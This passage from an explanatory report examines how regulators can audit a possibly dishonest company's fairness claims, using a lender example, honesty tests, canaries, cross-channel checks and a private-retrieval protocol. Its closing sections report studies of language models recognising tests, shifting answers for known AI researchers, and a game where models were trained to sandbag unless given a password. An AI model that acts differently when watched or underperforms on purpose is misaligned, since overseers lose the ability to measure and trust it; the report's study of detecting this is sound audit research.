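A lender that starts with a fairer model, with a gap of 0.10, can also reach 0.92, because it has more decisions it can change for the worse (N is 4,500).

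The perfect choice of queries is also unrealistic. The auditor would have to know in advance whom the lender approves, and it would ask only about refusals in group A and approvals in group B. The gap among those people does not reflect the gap among all customers. Verma and colleagues therefore also consider an auditor whose queries must reproduce the overall gap to within a set margin. If the auditor draws half its queries from each group and the margin is 0.05, the lender in our example can widen its gap by at least 0.75 instead of 0.72.

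They compared these limits with real models by searching for the most biased model that still gave the audited answers. They used logistic regression, a linear method, on three datasets and a small neural network on one of them, the student data. The gap always grew by less than the theoretical limit. On the COMPAS data, logistic regression could hardly shift the gap once the audit had more than about 50 queries, although 50 queries barely lower the theoretical limit. Choosing queries close to the model's dividing line between approval and refusal left less room to shift the gap than choosing them at random, especially for the neural network.

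These results are consistent with the finding that no strategy beats random sampling, because that finding applies only to models that can fit any answers. They show that the formula predicts poorly for a company limited to a simple model.

### Relaxing the assumptions

To produce a gap of 0.92, a lender would have to disregard accuracy, approving nearly everyone in group A and refusing nearly everyone in group B regardless of who is likely to repay. A lender that wants to make money would rather return to its most profitable model.

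Suppose the lender's preferred model has a gap of 0.15 among 10,000 customers, half of them in each group, and that the lender passed the audit by falsely reporting that it had approved ten customers in group B. If the regulator might check those ten cases again, the lender can approve them and use its preferred model for everyone else. All its answers then match its decisions, and the gap is still 0.148. The very large gaps in the theory disappear once the lender cares about accuracy, but it can still stand by a few hundred answers while giving up almost nothing.

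To change only those ten answers, the lender has to be able to make exceptions for individual applicants. Godinot and colleagues (2026) assume that it can, since a company can override selected answers without retraining its model. If the lender could only retrain, it might be unable to change those ten answers without changing others. Ten would still be the minimum, but the lender could have to change more.

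Overriding matters more after the audit, because it can cancel the advantage of auditing a simple model. The lender with the credit score cutoff could store the regulator's ten queries and its answers to them, then apply a new cutoff to everyone else. The regulator could not detect the change by repeating those queries. Knowing the family of models therefore helps only if the regulator can verify that the whole system, including any exceptions, belongs to it. The regulator could, for instance, make the lender commit to a fixed model before the lender sees the queries.

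The theory of later changes also assumes that the auditor only repeats its old queries. A new random sample of 400 customers would expose a gap of 0.92 immediately, and a lender with a gap of 0.148 would fail about five times out of six. To pass again, the lender would have to recognise the new queries too. Repeated audits are therefore a strong defence against a change of model if the regulator can disguise its queries.

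An auditee that falsifies its answers at random is easier to audit. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*, assume that the company falsifies any given answer with a probability below one half. Their auditor asks the company to compare people from different groups, repeats each comparison with similar people, and accepts the most common answer. Suppose the audit requires 400 comparisons and similar people receive different treatment 10% of the time. By their formula, about 50 repetitions of each comparison give 95% confidence if the company falsifies up to 10% of its answers, but it takes about 3,000 if the company falsifies 40%. A lender that chooses which answers to falsify can violate the assumption. If it concentrates its false approvals among similar applicants, such as those just below its cutoff, the most common answer will be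 false.

The calculations so far use the demographic parity gap, which counts every applicant. A fairness measure that counts fewer people can be easier to falsify. Equal opportunity, another common measure, compares approval rates only among people who would repay. Godinot and colleagues (2026) extend their rule to it by replacing the size of each group with the number of its members who count towards the measure. If 100 of the 200 applicants in each group would repay, one false answer moves the gap by 0.01, so hiding an excess of 0.05 takes five false answers instead of ten.

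Testing several measures at once makes falsification harder. The lender needs at least as many false answers as the most demanding measure requires on its own, and a change that improves the result on one measure may worsen it on another. For example, false approvals for group B applicants who would default narrow the demographic parity gap, but they can create a gap in how often the lender approves people who don't repay. The regulator needs its own information about who repaid to measure that second gap.

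## Checking answers against evidence the auditee does not control

A regulator that knows which applicants repaid their loans can also check whether the lender's answers are believable. A lending model is built to predict repayment, so its actual decisions should mostly match who repaid. Answers falsified to narrow a gap will often match repayment less well.

In the honesty test of Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025), the auditor checks whether an honest model would plausibly give the auditee's answers. The auditor judges this using its prior, which is its independent knowledge of how an honest system would answer. Formally, the prior is the set of models the auditor could reasonably expect to find, given the task. An auditee passes only if its answers are fair and fit a model in that set.

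### Why the auditee must not know the prior

Suppose the regulator has repayment records for all 400 applicants, from this lender or others, and lets the lender's answers disagree with them in at most 80 cases. The lender's honest answers disagree in 60 cases. As before, the lender needs ten false approvals in group B to pass the fairness test.

If the lender can see the records, it will pick ten people in group B whom it refused but who repaid a loan elsewhere. Each false approval then agrees with the records, so the number of disagreements falls from 60 to 50, and the lender looks fairer and more accurate than it is.

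Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that this is possible whenever at least one set of answers is both fair and plausible. If there were no such set, the auditor would know before asking anything that every plausible model was unfair, and would not need an audit. A company that knows the prior can work out which answers pass both tests and send those, whatever its real model does. The proof holds for any number of queries, so a larger audit gives no protection.

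The same is true of a prior that comes from the company. If the lender declares that it uses a credit score cutoff, it can choose a cutoff that satisfies the regulator and use it to answer every query.

### A private labelled dataset

The researchers therefore propose that the auditor collect its own dataset of cases with known correct answers and keep it private. The auditor sets an error threshold and treats a model as plausible if its error on this dataset is below that threshold.

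Keeping the records private is only a partial defence, because the lender has its own records and a model trained on them. In the strategy the researchers analyse, the lender starts from its honest answers, which should pass the honesty test, and changes as few of them as it can to make the set fair.

The effect on the number of errors depends on which answers the lender changes. A false approval for someone who was bound to default adds an error. But if the lender thinks an applicant is equally likely to repay or default, a false approval is as likely to remove an error as to add one, so ten such answers would leave the expected number of errors at 60.

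### What the detection theorem says

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also derive the probability that the honesty test catches a company that uses this strategy. They treat the answers to n queries as a point in n-dimensional space. The plausible answers form a ball around the correct ones, with radius τ set by the error threshold. The perfectly fair answers form a flat surface at a distance δ from the centre of the ball. The company moves its honest answers to the nearest point on that surface, and the auditor catches it if that point lies outside the ball.

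With r = δ/τ, the probability is

P = 1 − [J + r(1 − r²)^((n−1)/2)] / W

where J is the integral of sinⁿθ from 0 to arccos r, and W is the same integral from 0 to π/2. (The paper prints a minus sign in place of the plus, which can give probabilities above 1. Its own calculation of the volumes leads to the plus.)

If the correct answers are themselves perfectly fair, r is 0 and the auditor never catches the company, because moving its answers to the fair surface never takes them further from the correct ones and usually brings them closer. If r is 1, the ball only just touches the fair surface and the auditor always catches the company. In between, the probability of catching the company rises quickly with r. With 400 queries, it is about 20% for r = 0.05, 74% for r = 0.1 and 99.9% for r = 0.2.

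These figures are probably too optimistic, because the theorem assumes that the honest answers are equally likely to be anywhere in the ball. In 400 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. Distance here is the square root of the number of errors, so with a limit of 80 errors, the assumption implies that a typical honest lender makes about 79.7. Almost any change would push such a lender over the limit, whereas our lender makes 60 errors and could make 20 more without exceeding it.

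### Missed manipulation and false accusation

The theorem also assumes that an honest company never fails the honesty test. In practice, the regulator has to choose a threshold without knowing exactly how accurate an honest model would be, and even an honest company's error count varies by chance.

Suppose an honest lender's model is wrong about 15% of applicants. On 400 applicants, it makes 60 errors on average, with a standard deviation of about seven. The table compares an honest lender with one that has falsified ten answers, assuming each one adds an error.

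| Errors allowed | Honest lender wrongly accused | Lender with ten false answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 47% | 91% |
| 66 | 18% | 68% |
| 72 | 4% | 36% |

If the lender gives its false answers in the cases it is least sure about, the regulator catches it only slightly more often than it wrongly accuses an honest lender.

A larger dataset reduces the effect of chance. With 4,000 applicants and a limit of 640 errors, the regulator would wrongly accuse about 4% of honest lenders and catch nearly every lender that gave 100 false answers, each adding an error. But this limit works only if the regulator knows that honest models are wrong 15% of the time. If they might be wrong anywhere between 13% and 17% of the time, the limit has to be about 720 to keep false accusations rare among the least accurate honest lenders. A lender whose model makes 520 errors can then add 100 false answers, bringing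 its total to 620, and still pass.

The experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show the same difficulty. They used data derived from the US census to predict whether people in Minnesota had jobs, comparing people recorded as white with everyone else. They also trained image models to recognise features such as a smile in celebrity photographs, comparing men with women. To simulate a dishonest company, they applied four published methods for making a model fairer only to the answers the auditor would see.

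Most of these methods could hide the model's entire gap, typically 10 to 20 percentage points, if the auditor did not check for honesty. The researchers then set the error threshold at the error rate of the most accurate model they had trained, and varied the auditor's dataset from 100 to 5,000 cases. For smiles, the gap a company could hide undetected shrank towards zero as the dataset grew. For the other photographic feature and for both employment models, a company could still hide some of the gap even with the largest datasets.

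Smiles are easy to recognise, so honest companies' models make few errors and differ little in accuracy, which lets the auditor set a tight threshold. Lending is probably more like the employment task than the smile task, because people with identical applications can have different outcomes. The researchers did not measure how many honest companies their threshold would accuse. Since they based it on the best available model, an honest company with a mediocre model could easily fail.

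### Canaries

The refusal letter that applicant 212 received last spring can give much stronger evidence of a false answer than repayment records can, because it shows what the lender decided rather than what it should have decided. If the lender now reports an approval for the same application, the regulator can treat the mismatch as evidence of a false answer without knowing how accurate honest models are.

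Queries with a known answer of this kind can serve as canaries. The auditor mixes them with its other queries, and a single changed answer is enough to expose the company. As with random checks of records, the chance of detection depends on the share of false answers. With k canaries, m false answers among the n in the audit set, and a probability q that the company fails to recognise a canary, it is

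1 − (1 − q·m/n)^k

Suppose q is 0.8 and the audit set has 400 queries. If a lender changes 20 answers, the chance of detection is 18% with 5 canaries and 87% with 50. With 50 canaries, the chance falls to 64% if the lender changes 10 answers, as ours does, and to 18% if it changes only 2.

Canaries are therefore least likely to catch a company that needs only a few false answers. Godinot and colleagues (2026) calculate that 50 canaries would have a 68% chance of catching a company that hides half its gap on the COMPAS data, a 20% chance on the credit card data and a 1.5% chance on the hate-speech data, where seven false answers are enough. They also combine canaries with a hidden audit set, which forces the company to change more answers.

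#### Where the known answers come from

Godinot and colleagues suggest two sources of known answers: querying the company's public service, or asking a crowd of people to label the cases. Their formula assumes that the honest model would give the known answer, which often won't be true of crowd labels. If an honest model disagrees with the crowd 15% of the time, a test with five canaries would wrongly expose an honest company 56% of the time. The auditor would have to count disagreements and set a threshold, as it does with a labelled dataset.

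The value of q is also hard to estimate. A lender keeps copies of its decisions, so it can search its archive for each application in the audit. If it finds a match, it can repeat its original answer and give false answers only for applicants it has never seen. Then q could be close to zero, even if the canaries look ordinary.

The regulator can make the search useless by choosing all 400 queries from past applicants. The lender will find them all in its archive, but it won't know which applicants have shown their letters to the regulator.

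### Comparing two channels

The same idea works on a larger scale if the regulator can see many of the decisions that ordinary customers receive. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023, since revised) compares a company's official audit interface with a second source that the company does not control, such as the website that customers use. "Fairwashing" is the paper's term for making an unfair system look fair.

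They first prove that an auditor who has only the audit interface cannot detect any manipulation that meets the fairness standard. The company knows the queries and the measure, so it can return answers that pass, and the auditor has no outside evidence to check them against.

The fairness measure is the approval rate in the disadvantaged group divided by the rate in the other group. It must be at least 80%, a rule of thumb from American employment regulation. Our lender approves 45% of group B and 60% of group A, so its ratio is 75% and it fails. Six false approvals in group B would raise the ratio to exactly 80%.

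If the two channels should match perfectly, a single mismatch exposes a false answer. The researchers' example is a social network whose data interface should return the same posts as its website. Usually the match is less exact. For instance, a hiring tool's audit interface may have a field for gender, while the public form only takes a CV, so the auditor has to guess gender from first names. Some guesses will be wrong, making an honest company appear to contradict itself.

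#### Telling false answers from bad matches

The auditor can allow for this if it knows how often its matching method is right. Let a be that share and g the share of compared answers that the company has changed. The researchers give the chance of a mismatch as

g·a + (1 − g)(1 − a)

A mismatch can come from a changed answer that the auditor matches correctly or from an honest answer that it matches wrongly. With 127 comparisons and a matching method that is right 94.2% of the time, an honest company produces about 7 mismatches on average. If the auditor accuses only companies with more than 12 mismatches, it wrongly accuses an honest company about 3% of the time.

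Our lender needs only six false answers out of 400, or 1.5%. By the formula, that raises the expected number of mismatches from 7 to 9, and the auditor catches the lender 12% of the time. In a larger audit with the same share of false answers, an auditor who made 2,000 comparisons would catch the lender about 78% of the time.

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2023) also prove that the comparison is useless if the company can influence the auditor's estimate of a. If our lender convinced the regulator that the matching method was right only 93% of the time, instead of 94.2%, the regulator would expect about 9 mismatches and find nothing suspicious. The auditor should therefore take its estimate from outside sources, such as a census or a population survey, though an honest mistake of the same size would have the same effect.

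#### The experiments on imperfect sources

The researchers simulated the comparison with census data, using a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. The model was severely biased, giving women the favourable prediction only 24% as often as men. To reach the 80% standard, the company had to change 32% of the unfavourable answers for women.

They added common French first names to the records and guessed gender from the last letters, which gave the 94.2% accuracy. With 127 comparisons out of a budget of 750 queries, they report a 70% chance of catching the company. Their formula, taken at face value, gives nearly 100%, so the 70% is only a rough guide. Their general formula for the amount of manipulation that a single-source auditor can't see always gives a negative result, so it is also unreliable. The 32% comes from the simulation.

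The auditor caught the company between 37% and 80% of the time, depending on which of four methods the company used to choose its false answers. The rate was lowest when the company changed the answers for the women who had come closest to a favourable prediction. But the paper describes two of the methods in almost identical terms and reports 70% for one and 80% for the other, so small differences between methods mean little.

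Queries used for comparison are not available for measuring fairness. With one division of the budget that the researchers highlight, the auditor caught the company every time, but the fairness measure had a margin of error of 57 percentage points. The auditor could then show that the company had lied but could hardly say how unfair its system was.

In a second simulation with the COMPAS data, the model was so biased that the company had to change a large share of its answers, and the auditor caught it almost every time. The researchers conclude that a company cannot appear both fair and honest. This holds when the company's model is very biased, but a lender slightly over the limit can often appear both.

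### Why honest sources disagree

A mismatch between two channels justifies further questions but doesn't prove bad faith. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2023) cite discrepancies that researchers found between TikTok's official data interface and its public app around the 2024 European elections. Such discrepancies could come from manipulation or from a faulty interface that nobody had checked.

A common innocent explanation for a mismatch is that something changed over time. The lender may have updated its model since applicant 212 applied last spring, or she may have paid off a debt. The regulator can reduce this problem by asking for the decision on her original application from the version of the model in use when she applied. For a social network, it can collect both sets of data within the same hour, before users delete or edit many posts.

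Personalisation is harder to deal with. The company shows people different posts depending on their past behaviour, and an audit interface may have no such history to use, so no single answer is the true one. The regulator can compare overall rates instead, such as the share of scam ads in each channel, but then the people who supply the data must resemble ordinary users. Volunteers may differ from ordinary users because, for example, people the lender has refused may be keener to send in their letters than people it has approved. That bias matters little when the regulator compares two answers for the same person, but it can badly distort a comparison of rates.

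Statistical tests can also compare whole distributions. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) examines how well such tests detect data that a company has altered to look fair. Some systems, such as language models, give varying answers to the same question. Checking them for a substituted model requires repeated queries and tests designed for that purpose.

The regulator can use repayment records to see whether an approved applicant repaid, but a refused applicant has no loan to repay unless another lender granted one. Refused applicants who found a loan elsewhere are probably better risks than those who did not. The records are therefore least reliable for the applicants the lender would refuse but report as approved.

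### Getting the evidence lawfully

Collecting decisions from real customers means handling personal financial data, so the regulator needs either the legal power to demand the data or the customers' consent. Sending invented applications through the lender's website avoids that problem, but a false loan application may be illegal unless the law makes an exception for audits. The lender's terms of use may also forbid automated collection from its website.

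The lender must not recognise the collector either. If it does, it can give the regulator the same false answers on the website as on the audit interface, and the answers from the two channels will match. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2023) suggest changing internet addresses and imitating the behaviour of ordinary users. Even with these steps, if the regulator sends its 400 audit queries first and then tries the same applications on the website, the lender can recognise the applications and repeat its false answers. The regulator does better to collect the public answers first and choose its audit queries from a large pool of similar cases.

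The researchers argue that regulators should have a legal right to collect data from the interfaces that the public uses. In their view, the EU's AI Act and Digital Services Act focus on dedicated audit interfaces and leave open whether regulators have this right. Without it, the company can control access to data from the public interfaces as well as from the audit interface.

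## Queries the auditee cannot recognise or predict

A lender can tailor its answers to an audit only if it knows when the audit will happen, which cases the regulator will examine, or which queries come from the regulator. The regulator can try to hide all three, but each requires a different precaution.

If the regulator arrives unannounced, the lender has no time to install a more lenient model or tidy its files. But once the queries begin, a lender that recognises them can still falsify its answers. Volkswagen's software, for example, detected emissions tests without being given their dates.

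Random selection keeps the lender from preparing the cases the regulator will check. It works even if the regulator announces the audit months ahead, as long as the lender must commit to its answers to every possible query before the regulator chooses any. Otherwise the lender can see which 400 queries were randomly chosen and then falsify the ten answers it needs to.

To stop a lender from falsifying answers as queries come in, the regulator needs queries that look like ordinary use. These are the hardest to arrange because many details can reveal that they are part of an audit.

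### What gives an audit away

If a regulator announces the dates of an audit, the lender knows when to look out for odd applications. A dedicated audit account or interface is worse, because it marks every query as part of the audit. Payment details and IP addresses can also identify the sender. In the Ad Library case, Meta's staff needed none of these clues, only a list of common searches.

The regulator's applications can also look odd as a batch. Suppose group B makes up a tenth of the lender's customers. An ordinary batch of 400 applications would include about 40 from group B, give or take 6, so a batch with 200 from each group, which makes cheating harder, would stand out. The regulator can avoid this by spreading the applications over a month. If the lender receives 1,000 applications a day, about 100 of them from group B, the 200 extra from group B add only about seven a day, which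 is less than the normal daily variation.

Invented applicants are harder to disguise, because a lender that looks them up at a credit bureau will find no history. A lender can also often recognise an audit by pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex.

An auditor who generates thousands of test queries for a language model by machine may produce a set that looks unlike real traffic, even if each query seems natural. The UK's AI Security Institute collected questions that people ask to find out whether they are talking to an AI, and these were much more diverse than machine-written questions with the same purpose.

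### What the law allows

European product law already provides for covert checks. *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019) requires that the national authorities that police products on sale have the power to inspect premises without notice, and the power to acquire samples under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. The AI Act applies that regulation to the AI systems it covers, and its *Article 74* lets authorities use both powers remotely. The national financial supervisor is normally the authority for high-risk systems that banks and other regulated financial firms use in their services.

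This partly provides the right that Garcia Bourrée and colleagues wanted, to collect data from the interfaces the public uses. An official could presumably subscribe to a chatbot under a false name and test it. It is less clear whether the official could send our lender invented loan applications, because the regulation refers to acquiring samples of a product, and a loan decision about a fictitious person is not obviously a sample. Member states may also require the authority to get a court's approval first.

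Providers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, get more warning. Under *Article 92* of the Act, when the European Commission requests access to a model for an evaluation, it must state its purpose and reasons and set a deadline. The provider therefore knows that an evaluation is coming and roughly what it is about.

In July 2026 the Commission gained a way to hide its queries from the provider. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it require the provider to switch off any logging that could record its access, to the extent needed to protect the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation. The Commission may also ask for every level of access that the provider's employees have. Without logs, the provider cannot study the queries afterwards to prepare for the next evaluation. But the Commission has to trust the provider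 to switch the logging off, and a provider that knows which connection the Commission uses could still serve a different model over it.

Outside researchers have no such powers, and a company's terms of use may forbid what they want to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) reviewed seven leading developers of generative AI. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding third-party AI research*, a policy brief on the paper, none offered comprehensive protection for independent testing, and companies often block such research through restrictive terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Some terms may have changed since then.

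The 2024 paper asks companies to promise that they will neither sue researchers who test in good faith nor suspend their accounts. These protections can conflict with secrecy, because if researchers have to register with the company to qualify, it knows which accounts are theirs and could treat them differently. An independent body could hold the list instead and confirm a researcher's status only after the company has suspended the account.

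### Hiding the audit set among known candidates

A regulator that cannot disguise its queries can still hide which of them count. Godinot and colleagues (2026) propose a protocol for this called R²esPIR, short for "Robust Research audit APIs enabled by Private Information Retrieval". For our lender, it would work as follows:

1. The regulator and the lender agree on a candidate set of, say, 2,000 applications, with 1,000 from each group.
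2. The lender runs its model on all 2,000 and stores the answers. It sends the regulator a commitment, a short cryptographic value that fixes the answers without revealing them.
3. The regulator secretly draws 400 of the applications at random and reads the lender's answers to those, using a method that does not let the lender see which answers it read.
4. The regulator computes the gap on the 400 answers and compares it with the tolerance, as in an ordinary audit.

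The lender can still falsify any of the 2,000 answers, but it has to do so before the draw, without knowing which ones will count. The lender does not have to change its model or how it runs it. The regulator can place canaries among the candidates and include them in the 400.

### Reading an answer in secret

Private information retrieval lets someone read an entry in a database without the database's owner learning which entry it was. Suppose the lender has four answers, with 1 for an approval and 0 for a refusal: 1, 0, 1, 1. The regulator wants the third. It could send the selection vector 0, 0, 1, 0 and ask the lender to multiply each answer by the number in the same position and add up the results:

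1×0 + 0×0 + 1×1 + 1×0 = 1

The result is the third answer, but the lender can see from the vector which answer the regulator wanted. The regulator therefore encrypts each number in the vector, using a type of encryption that lets the lender do the sum without decrypting anything.

A toy version uses only the last two digits of every number. The regulator keeps a secret number, 7. For each position, it picks a random number a and computes b = 7a plus a small random error. It adds 50 to b in the position it wants to read, then sends the lender only the pairs (a, b).

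| Position | Lender's answer | Selection | Error | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 13 | 92 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 58 | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | +2 | 31 | 69 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | +1 | 84 | 89 |

The lender adds up the pairs in the positions where its answer is 1. The a's come to 128 and the b's to 250. It drops the hundreds and sends back (28, 50). The regulator subtracts 7 × 28 = 196 from 50 to get −146, then adds 200 to bring the result between 0 and 99, which gives 54. Since 54 is close to 50, the third answer is 1. If the third answer had been 0, the same steps would have given 2, which is close to 0.

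All four pairs look like random numbers to the lender. It could find a secret as small as 7 by trial and error, so real schemes use a long list of secret numbers. The small errors keep the lender from working out those numbers. The lender also has to include every entry in its calculation, because if it could skip one, it would know that the regulator had not asked for that entry.

Godinot and colleagues use an existing scheme, VeriSimplePIR, that arranges the answers in a grid and does most of the computation in advance. It also lets the regulator check that the lender used the answers it had committed to. With a database of 128 KiB, enough for about a million yes-or-no answers if the lender packs them tightly, one retrieval took 1.1 milliseconds and about 8 KiB of traffic. With 8 GiB, it took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 MiB. At 1.1 milliseconds each, 400 retrievals from our lender's small database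 would take less than half a second. The measurements exclude the advance computation, and the lender also has to run its model on five times as many applications as in an ordinary audit.

The researchers' claim that the regulator learns only the answers it asked for seems too strong. In the scheme they describe, the regulator's encrypted query picks out a column of the grid, so the reply contains the whole column, and the regulator could decrypt all of it. This matters to a company that wants to keep its model secret.

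Once the lender has committed to its answers, it cannot change them, so the regulator could also name the 400 it wants to see. Private retrieval still has an advantage if the lender changes its model after the audit. The lender never finds out which 400 answers the regulator read, so to be safe it has to keep the new model consistent with all 2,000, and the regulator can reuse its canaries.

### The experiments on credit, COMPAS and hate-speech data

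Godinot and colleagues calculated how much the protocol would have helped on the same three datasets as before. They used part of each dataset as the candidate set and assumed that the auditor would read half of it. As before, the company wants to hide half of its gap, and under the new protocol it aims for at least an 80% chance of passing. The last two columns show how often 50 canaries would catch the company if it fails to recognise 80% of them.

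| Dataset and groups compared | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, hidden audit set | Caught, ordinary audit | Caught, hidden audit set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card default, by gender | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit card default, by education | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit card default, by marital status | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Credit card default, by age | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
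| COMPAS, by gender | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| COMPAS, by race | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| HateDay, by language | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The number of false answers roughly quadruples in every row, and the chance of detection nearly doubles wherever it started low. That chance remains tiny for the hate-speech data, because 26 false answers among 36,450 candidates are still very hard to find.

### How much harder cheating becomes

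These figures depend on how cautious the company is. The theorem behind them gives a number of false answers that is enough for the company to pass with probability at least 1 − δ:

m = (|d| − ε + γ) × N_min, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / n_min)

Here d is the true gap on the candidate set, ε the tolerance, N_min the size of the smaller group among the candidates and n_min the size of that group in the audit set. The company does not know which candidates will count, so it aims for a gap smaller than the tolerance by a safety margin, γ. The proof shows only that m false answers are enough. Fewer may be enough too, although the researchers sometimes describe m as a minimum.

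For COMPAS by race, the tolerance is 0.082 and the safety margin for an 80% chance of passing is about 0.11. Because the margin is larger than the tolerance, the company would have to push its gap below zero, which is impossible. In such cases, Godinot and colleagues count the false answers needed to remove the whole gap. They say such cases arose in some of their tests, but by their formula they arose in all seven. The gap here is 0.164 and the smaller group has 947 members, so removing the gap takes 0.164 × 947 = 155.3 false answers, rounded up to 156.

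The table therefore compares a company that removes half its gap in an ordinary audit with one that removes all of it when the audit set is hidden. This difference alone doubles the share of false answers, from 2.8% to 5.6%. The number of false answers doubles again because there are twice as many candidates as audited queries, but this second doubling doesn't help the canaries, which depend on the share.

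A company that accepts roughly even odds of passing needs to remove only half its gap on the candidate set. For COMPAS by race, that means 78 false answers out of 2,778, or 2.8%, the same share as in an ordinary audit. The canaries catch it 68% of the time, as before. By the usual estimate of sampling error, about 94 false answers would give it an 80% chance of passing, and the canaries would catch it about 75% of the time instead of 90%.

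The protocol still makes cheating less attractive, because the company can no longer be sure of passing. Suppose our lender has a gap of 0.15 among the 2,000 candidates, the tolerance is 0.10, and the regulator reads 200 answers from each group, including 50 canaries. The chances below are approximate.

| False answers among 2,000 | Passes the fairness test | Caught by canaries | Passes without being caught |
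|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | 0% | 13% |
| 50 | 50% | 64% | 18% |
| 87 | 80% | 83% | 14% |
| 123 | 95% | 92% | 8% |
| 150 | 98% | 95% | 4% |

In an ordinary audit, the lender needs ten false answers to be certain of passing the fairness test, and the canaries fail to detect them 36% of the time. With a hidden audit set, lying gives the lender at best about an 18% chance of passing undetected, only five percentage points more than its chance of passing by luck with honest answers. A lender that faces a heavy penalty for lying would be unlikely to take that risk.

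Without canaries or other outside evidence, the lender could falsify 150 answers, pass 98% of the time and run no risk of exposure. Hiding the audit set is therefore of little use unless the auditor can also recognise a false answer.

The random draw can also make an honest lender fail. A lender whose true gap among the candidates is 0.08 should pass, but it will fail about one time in three. The regulator could avoid this by reading all 2,000 answers, but a dishonest lender would then know exactly which answers count and could guarantee a pass with 50 false ones.

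Godinot and colleagues call the protocol a proof of concept and name several limits. Both sides know the candidate set, so the company can still manipulate its answers for the whole set. If the candidates do not resemble real customers, passing the audit is weak evidence of how the company treats those customers. This is more likely if the company proposes the candidates, which the protocol allows. Small audit sets and very unequal groups also weaken the protocol, as the hate-speech results show.

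One suggestion is to ask the company to label the smaller group first. If it later needed more false answers, it would have to give them in the larger group, where each one changes the gap between the groups less. But a company that already has the full list can plan all its false answers before it labels anyone. This would work better if the regulator also revealed the list one group at a time.

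A stronger alternative is for the company to commit to a model and run it on encrypted applications. The company would never see the queries, and the two sides would not need to agree on candidates. However, this would take more computation. A neural network would need at least one encrypted matrix multiplication per layer for each query, whereas a retrieval needs only one. Developers would also often have to adapt the model first.

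### Models that respond differently under test

With a language model, hiding the audit from the company may not be enough, because the model's answers can change when the input looks like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 responded to a clumsy test of political flattery with "I think you're testing me". According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, a study of 1,000 transcripts found that leading models were good at distinguishing tests from real use.

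Testers sometimes write part of a conversation themselves and present it to the model as its own earlier words. In experiments by the AI Security Institute, Claude Opus 4.5, when asked, identified 9% to 35% of planted passages that went against its preferences, and raised no false alarms.

The user's name can also make a difference. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce published *User awareness in frontier models*, in which Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues gave models the same tasks under 280 user identities. Seventy were well-known people in AI, many of them safety researchers, seventy had invented names but the same employers, seventy were celebrities from other fields, and seventy were ordinary Americans. The researchers supplied the identities through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which shows the model a logged-in user's email address.

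The user's identity was irrelevant to every task. The model predicted its own behaviour in a dilemma, estimated its chance of solving a hard problem, graded another answer, or responded to a request that might be harmful. When the user was a well-known AI figure, Claude was on average 1.4 percentage points less confident in its predictions about itself and 1.5 points less confident that it could solve the problems. Its grades were 0.11 points lower on a ten-point scale. When the user was an unknown employee of the same organisations, the differences were in the same direction but smaller.

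Some individuals produced much larger changes. For Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic, confidence fell by 5 points and Claude treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. The researchers then compared her with ordinary users on 24 models from six families, and confidence was lower for her on 22 of them. The difference was statistically significant on 16.

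They also ran the full set of identities on GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. Confidence and grades shifted in similar ways, but different identities had the largest effects, so an auditor cannot draw up one list of names to avoid for every model.

Older models often mentioned the user's identity in their written reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 30% of cases and GLM-4.6 in 64%. The latest Claude and GPT models did so in less than 3%, although their answers still changed. Among recent models, Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%. A model's written reasoning is therefore an unreliable guide to whether the model has recognised a test. In its own 2026 audit, Anthropic chose its main case studies from transcripts in which the model did not mention an evaluation, and acknowledged that this fell far short of proof.

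The average effects are small, and the researchers had chosen tasks where a pilot study had already shown an effect. Several more clear-cut tasks, including one that asked the model to judge whether another system had cheated, showed no effect. The study also mostly measured what models say about themselves and how they answer fixed questions, not how well they do important work. Even so, an auditor can easily avoid the problem by not using a recognisable name or employer. Claude's confidence also fell when the researchers described unknown users' jobs as testing Claude for misbehaviour, and for some of these users it discussed the possibility of an evaluation in up to 48% of its responses.

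#### The UK game on deliberate underperformance

A model that performs worse on tests than it can is "sandbagging". Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested how well auditors can detect this. One team at the AI Security Institute trained five models, and a second team had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests.

Two of the five models performed badly unless the prompt contained a password. The password had to raise their scores by at least ten percentage points on at least one test, to prove that they had the ability. The other three were decoys with no hidden ability. The first team could give any of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the investigators.

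The second team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal signals. It classified only one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbaggers and wrongly labelling all three decoys as sandbaggers. It then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models on up to sixteen worked examples per test. With these it classified two of the five correctly, still worse than guessing.

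Training on a single correct example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbaggers. But training also improved some of the decoys, so a higher score afterwards did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Restoring a model's performance may be enough for an auditor who mainly wants to know how dangerous the model could be, but it does not show whether the company acted in good faith.

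The researchers directly trained the models to underperform, which resembles what a dishonest developer might do. A model that began to sandbag without anyone intending it might be easier or harder to detect. The game also involved only one team of investigators, and both sandbagging models came from the same base model, so the results do not give a general detection rate. The AI Security Institute points out in its summary, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, that the more promising methods need deeper access than outside testers often get.

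### Sampling real use

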